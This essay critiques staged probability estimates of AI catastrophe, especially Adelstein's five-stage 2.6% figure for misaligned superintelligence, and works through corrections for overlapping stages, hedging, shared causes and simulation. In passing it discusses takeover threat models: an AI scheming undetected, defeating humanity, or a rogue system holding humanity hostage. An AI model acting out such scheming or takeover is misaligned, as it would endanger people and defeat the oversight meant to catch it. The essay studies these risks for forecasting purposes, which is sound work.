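One reader of the results suggested that the worried group relies on long arguments because its position requires them, rather than because it has a taste for them. Nobody has ever built a technology that wiped out humanity, so a sceptic need only point to history. Someone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen, which takes several steps.

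Another reader accepted the explanation but didn't think it helped the worried group. This reader argued that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their good forecasting records. That is a fair reason to distrust a high estimate that depends on every step of one story. It is a weaker reason if the steps are broad or if the same outcome could happen in other ways.

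Another reader pointed out that the worried group's summary of its own position began by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, a claim that the sceptics' summary of that position left out. The sceptics may therefore have been looking for the steps to catastrophe while the worried group looked for the steps to survival. Asking both groups to use the same number of stages would not have settled which outcome they should split into stages.

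## A worked comparison with uneven stages, and how to correct it

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, made the five-stage estimate that Harms criticised. His forecast splits misalignment into stages but does not split up the other dangers from AI. It comes from his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. Adelstein listed five things that could prevent this and estimated the chance that each would work if the ones before it had failed.

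| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails | Share of all futures it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| People never build superintelligent AI | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Ordinary training aligns it | 70% | 30% | 63% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% | 18.9% |
| People shut it down after near misses | 60% | 40% | 4.9% |
| It can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 0.6% |

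The remaining 2.6% of futures end with misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

Adelstein estimated about an 8% chance that AI will be used in the near future to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment "in other ways". He didn't split this figure. By his estimates, these other dangers are about three times as likely as catastrophe from misaligned AI.

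Harms takes the 8% to mean misuse, but Adelstein's category of "other ways" is wider. *Risk Areas*, an overview of dangers from advanced AI, lists two besides misuse and misalignment: mistakes, in which a system does harm without realising it, and structural risks, in which many agents interact badly and none is at fault. Adelstein's category could include either, so the 8% is at best an upper limit on what Adelstein would give to misuse alone.

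### The defence and the reply

Adelstein denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He said that his stages were conditional and that his case differed from Silver's. He argued that a Trump who had passed the first three stages would very likely pass the rest, but a misaligned AI that had given no warning might still fail to defeat humanity. He was still defending the 2.6% in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* in February 2026, where the host, Liron Shapira, raised the same objection and put the risk at 50%.

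Harms replied that the two alignment stages overlap. Adelstein uses "ordinary training" to mean the amount of training companies would do anyway to produce a powerful agent. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer. When he explains why better methods would probably work, he again mentions steering the AI through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. But the better methods matter only if ordinary training has already failed. Harms called this double counting and asked whether a single alignment stage with a 91% chance of success would be more natural.

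Harms found the same problem in other stages. Adelstein hopes that developers will catch an AI scheming by reading its written reasoning or by building a lie detector. Catching a scheming AI doesn't fix it, and if the discovery frightens people into stopping, that success should be counted in the shutdown stage or in the chance that people never build superintelligent AI. At the last stage, Adelstein suggests that the AI might be unable to run the experiments it needs in secret. Harms answered that by then the scenario assumes that no warning has stopped it.

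Some of this overlap may be harmless. A method can fail with the effort companies would make anyway but succeed if they try much harder, so the failure of ordinary training doesn't mean reinforcement learning can't work. A reader of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that Adelstein had used "RLHF" as shorthand for today's alignment methods generally. Harms conceded that he should have checked, though another reader doubted that Adelstein used the term so consistently.

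The broader meaning makes the 70% for ordinary training easier to defend, because companies no longer rely on simple RLHF. But it also increases the overlap, because if all of today's methods have failed, many of the tools on Adelstein's list of better methods have failed too. His second 70% then has to come mostly from methods that nobody has invented yet.

Harms also named routes that the five stages leave out. Even if nearly all superintelligent systems are aligned, one rogue system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon that could kill everyone. People might also lose power gradually as AI systems outcompete them, without any attempt at a takeover.

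Harms's remaining complaint was that the shutdown stage hides five requirements. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms applied Adelstein's own arithmetic to these requirements. If each has an 80% chance, there is only about a one in three chance that all five come true. To get Adelstein's 60%, each would need about a 90% chance.

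But people who unite against an AI must have noticed it, so giving each requirement 80% without updating produces too low an answer. A lower number does have some independent support, though. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, gives people a 30% chance of identifying a misaligned AI and stopping it before it takes over. The blogger had given 20% a year earlier, and became more hopeful after companies and officials reacted to a series of AI incidents.

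### Whether the ranking survives

Merging the two alignment stages changes nothing by itself. A 91% chance of success leaves a 9% chance of failure, which is 0.3 × 0.3, so the total is still 2.6%. The merger matters only if it changes the forecaster's answer. Suppose Adelstein had asked a single question, whether anyone would align superintelligent AI in time, and had given it the same 70% that he gave each separate stage. Then

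0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.086

Misaligned catastrophe would have an 8.6% chance, just above the 8% for everything else, and the ranking would reverse.

However, the reversal needs an extreme assumption. Giving the merged stage 70% assumes that better methods never help once ordinary training has failed. Misaligned catastrophe reaches 8% only if the better methods have at most about a 7% chance of working. An optimist about ordinary training would probably give later research a higher chance than that.

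Smaller changes can combine to have the same effect. If better methods have a 40% chance of working instead of 70%, and shutdown has a 33% chance instead of 60%, the product is 8.7%.

Omitted routes could matter just as much. Adelstein's numbers imply that people build superintelligent AI and align it in 82% of futures. If 5% of those futures still ended in catastrophe because some AI went rogue, the total would rise from 2.6% to 6.7%. If 7% did, it would exceed the 8% for other dangers. But a gradual loss of power to systems that each behave as intended might already be counted under "other ways". An analyst has to put each route in only one category to avoid counting it twice.

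| Change to Adelstein's estimate | Misaligned catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| One alignment stage with a 91% chance of success | 2.6% |
| One alignment stage with an 80% chance of success | 5.8% |
| One alignment stage with a 70% chance of success | 8.6% |
| Shutdown at 33% | 4.3% |
| Shutdown at 33% and better methods at 40% | 8.7% |
| Catastrophe in 5% of futures with aligned AI | 6.7% |
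| Hedging undone (λ = 0.7) | 1.6% |

The last row shows that hedging can't justify a higher figure. Undoing the hedging lowers the three stage probabilities that are below one half and raises the other two, but the decreases outweigh the increases. The same correction lowers the unsplit 8% to 3%, which narrows the gap between the two risks from a factor of three to a little under two.

Adelstein also said that someone who found the questions too hard and gave every stage 50% would get 3.1%. His own total is close to that only by coincidence, since his stage probabilities range from 30% to 90%. The case for a higher figure therefore depends on weak conditioning, overlapping stages and omitted routes.

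### Splitting both risks or neither

The most obvious remedy is to treat the two risks alike. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that misusing an AI agent will mostly mean telling it to do something on its own, so misuse and misalignment will look identical in many ways after the first step. The later stages of Adelstein's estimate could then apply to both.

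Suppose that catastrophic misuse also needs superintelligent AI (90%), has to survive the chance of a shutdown (40%), and needs an AI that can defeat humanity (80%). If the 8% were all misuse, it would imply a 28% chance that somebody turns such an AI towards catastrophe and gets past its safeguards:

0.9 × 0.28 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.08

That is three times the 9% chance that Adelstein gives to both kinds of alignment failing. He may believe the higher figure, but he never had to defend it because he did not split the 8% into stages.

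The shared stages don't fit every kind of misuse. If the people misusing the AI run a powerful government, they are unlikely to shut it down. Without the shutdown stage, the implied chance falls from 28% to 11%. Terrorists with an engineered virus might not need superintelligent AI. Forcing both risks into the same stages can introduce errors that separate lists would avoid.

Estimating each risk as a single figure removes the difference in method but hides the reasons for the estimates. Adelstein once gave the AI a 70% chance of being able to defeat humanity, then raised this to 80% after learning that advanced models might soon run on an ordinary computer instead of needing a data centre. This raised the total from 2.3% to 2.6%. Because this estimate was split into stages, readers can see what changed and decide whether it deserved that much weight.

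### Why equal numbers of stages aren't enough

Two estimates can have the same number of stages and still be distorted by different amounts. Suppose two scenarios each have six stages and a true probability of 25%. In one, every stage has a probability of 79%. In the other, five stages are at 99% and the sixth is at 26%. A forecaster who hedges with λ = 0.7 gives the first scenario 14% and the second 27%.

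Counting stages also doesn't account for how much each one covers. Adelstein's single shutdown stage corresponds to five requirements on Harms's list. Dividing the 8% into five trivial stages, such as a terrorist buying a computer and then switching it on, would make the counts more even without making the comparison fairer.

The estimates being compared must also cover similar outcomes over the same period. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that an assessment of existential risk must specify the endpoint and the period it covers. Adelstein's two outcomes are similar, since both include extinction and disempowerment, but his periods differ. His 8% is for the near future, while he told Harms that his 90% for building superintelligent AI covers any time up to the very distant future.

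Correcting this mismatch would widen the gap between the risks. If he gave superintelligent AI only a 60% chance of being built in the near future and kept his other numbers, his estimate for misaligned catastrophe would fall to 1.7%. An analyst who corrects only the faults that make misalignment look too unlikely would miss this one.

The same paper warns against multiplying the chances of avoiding separate catastrophes, because the events may overlap or share causes. Multiplying Adelstein's 97.4% chance of avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI by his 92% chance of avoiding the others gives an 89.6% chance of avoiding them all, or a total risk of 10.4%. That is correct only if the two risks are independent, and bad government regulation of AI would probably increase both.

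### Estimating each risk twice

A forecaster can also estimate each risk directly and then explain any difference from the staged estimate. Adelstein didn't do this, though he agreed with the philosopher Will MacAskill that the risk of AI takeover is high but not extremely high (for example, 1% to 40%). His staged estimate of 2.6% is near the bottom of that range. If his direct estimate were, say, 10%, he would need to find a stage he had judged too optimistically or a route he had left out, or conclude that the direct estimate was wrong.

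A difference between the staged and direct estimates doesn't always mean there is a mistake in the stages. In the hedging model, someone whose evidence supports 1.6% would get 2.6% from Adelstein's five stages but 5.3% from a direct question, so the staged estimate is more accurate. It is better to ask for the direct estimate first, because a forecaster who has already seen the product of the stages may simply repeat it, as many of the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report may have done.

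*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* tries to reconcile the two kinds of estimate. It considers 11 claims that could each save humanity if true, and calculates a 42.2% chance of doom from the probabilities that they are false. So even a list of 11 stages doesn't have to produce a low number. It then compares this result with the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, a less extreme outcome than extinction.

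The post explains the gap partly by the superforecasters' record of underestimating AI progress. They had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But the blogger still trusted them more than the staged estimate and gave their figure a weight of 60%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The blogger admitted that the weight was largely arbitrary and that combining the numbers on a logarithmic scale was another option. With the same weights, averaging the log-odds gives 4.9%. A year earlier, the stages had given 37.5%, but the blogger had reduced this to 3.38% to allow for other considerations. Over that year, the final estimate rose fivefold while the staged estimate barely changed. Asking for two estimates can reveal a disagreement, but it doesn't provide a way to settle it.

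### Redrawing the stages

Merging and splitting stages in several ways shows whether an estimate depends on how the forecaster divided the stages. Harms would replace Adelstein's five stages with two. The first is that people might not build superintelligent AI, perhaps because of a warning. The second is that, if they do build it, things might be fine.

Adelstein's numbers can be rearranged to fit. In 10% of futures, people never build superintelligent AI, and in another 4.9% they shut it down. To give the same total of 2.6%, 3.0% of the remaining 85.1% must end in catastrophe. The shutdown stage can't move to the front and keep its 60%, because that figure assumes that the AI is misaligned, and in most of Adelstein's futures the AI is aligned and nobody has reason to shut it down.

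The two-stage version makes it easier for Adelstein to check whether he believes there is a 97% chance that things will be fine if people build superintelligent AI and don't shut it down. Harms thinks that anyone who gives doom less than a 5% chance, assuming that people build superintelligent AI, is overconfident or uninformed. If Adelstein is comfortable with 97%, the five stages haven't misled him about his own view, though the view may still be wrong.

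Redrawing the stages can also be a way to get the answer one wants. Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages into a single question, which is likely to raise the estimated risk, and splitting the shutdown stage into more requirements for success, which also raises it. Each change has a good argument for it, but both favour his conclusion. An analyst can guard against this by choosing the stages before assigning any numbers, or by publishing results for several sets of stages. The estimates for each set also need to be made afresh. Carlsmith's three-premise check was weak partly because he already had the six-premise answer in mind.

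### Arguing for survival as well

Adelstein's list already consists of ways to survive, but multiplying their chances of failure makes it easy to overlook how much each one contributes. Of the 97.4% chance of survival, 63 percentage points come from ordinary training and 19 from better methods. Shutdown and the AI's inability to win together contribute less than six. Ordinary training therefore deserves most of the scrutiny when checking his optimism. If it had a 50% chance of working instead of 70%, the risk would rise from 2.6% to 4.3%.

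Writing out the argument for survival would also mean specifying what success requires. Lifland's concern about the number of developers applies here, because it isn't clear whether ordinary training has to work once or for every developer. If three developers each had an independent 70% chance of success, there would be a 34% chance that all three succeed. Using that number at his second stage raises the total to 5.7%.

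This correction is probably too large, because developers copy one another's methods and are likely to succeed or fail together. Writing out both arguments is useful because their assumptions about how the requirements are linked must then be consistent.

### Modelling shared causes

Forecasters can write down a cause that affects several stages and calculate its effect, rather than trusting themselves to update at every stage. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard. Ordinary training and better methods each fail with probability 0.9 if it is hard and 0.1 if it is easy. Assume that the two fail independently once the difficulty is known.

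Taken separately, each fails with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%, the same figure that Adelstein uses. But the chance that both fail is

0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 21%

and not 9%. Once ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods also fail rises from 30% to 70%. With Adelstein's other numbers unchanged, the risk of misaligned catastrophe is 6.0%.

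Adelstein could answer that his 30% already takes the failure of ordinary training into account. To test this, one could ask him how likely better methods would be to work if he didn't know whether ordinary training had failed. If he said 90%, he would have lowered his estimate to allow for the failure, but if he still said 70%, he would be treating it as no evidence about how hard alignment is.

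The weakness of this remedy is that the forecaster has to invent the causes and their strength. The same 30% figures give 2.6% if the two alignment stages are independent, 8.6% if better methods always fail when ordinary training does, and something in between if the link is weaker. The answer would be below 2.6% if failure in one stage made the other more likely to succeed, for instance by persuading companies to spend more on safety.

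In *What are the odds*, Grossi (2025) discusses a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that resembles the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which disaster happens only if every safeguard fails. He argues that the relationships between the safeguards make doom more likely than someone with no opinion about any of them might first suppose. If each of five safeguards has a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 3.1% if they fail independently and 50% if they always fail together.

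*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) draws a tree instead of a chain, which makes it easier to include a second route. Its first route to doom requires transformative AI, an AI takeover and misalignment. On the second, the AI that takes over is aligned but people can't correct it. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the probabilities of transformative AI, takeover, misalignment and an AI that people can't correct, the total is

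*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄

Adelstein's estimate could include a similar branch for futures in which most systems are aligned but a rogue one causes a catastrophe. Drawing the branch shows what the estimate left out, though the forecaster still has to guess the branch's probability.

### Carrying uncertainty through

All five of Adelstein's numbers are uncertain, and a simulation can show how much this affects the final estimate. The analyst gives each stage a range instead of a single value. A computer then draws a value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible risks.

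If a simulation draws each stage's probability independently, its average result is the product of the stage averages, however wide the ranges are. A simulation centred on Adelstein's numbers would therefore still average 2.6%. It can correct the estimate for shared causes only if the analyst builds them in, so that a draw in which alignment is hard affects both alignment stages.

How an analyst summarises the spread also matters. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates estimated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. He argued that averages are misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

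In the model with easy and hard alignment, the risk of catastrophe is 23% if alignment is hard and 0.3% if it is easy. Alignment has a 75% chance of being easy, so we probably live in a world where the risk is below 1%. But the overall chance of catastrophe is 6.0%, nearly all of it from the hard case. Averaging the log-odds of the two cases gives 0.9%, which is far too low an estimate of that overall chance.

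Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk* disputed this kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. One asked whether it made sense to form a probability that way across possible worlds. Another defended it as a good default, with some exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally well-informed people. Combining forecasts is a different task from averaging across possible worlds. Forecasters may disagree because some of them are mistaken, and a geometric mean limits the influence of an extreme opinion. But if each case is a way the world might be, the ordinary weighted average gives the probability.

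A simulation can also compare the two risks case by case. If the 8% for other dangers doesn't depend on how hard alignment is, misaligned catastrophe is nearly three times as likely as the other dangers when alignment is hard, and about a thirtieth as likely when it is easy. Evidence about the difficulty of alignment could then reverse the ranking even if both risks had the same number of stages.
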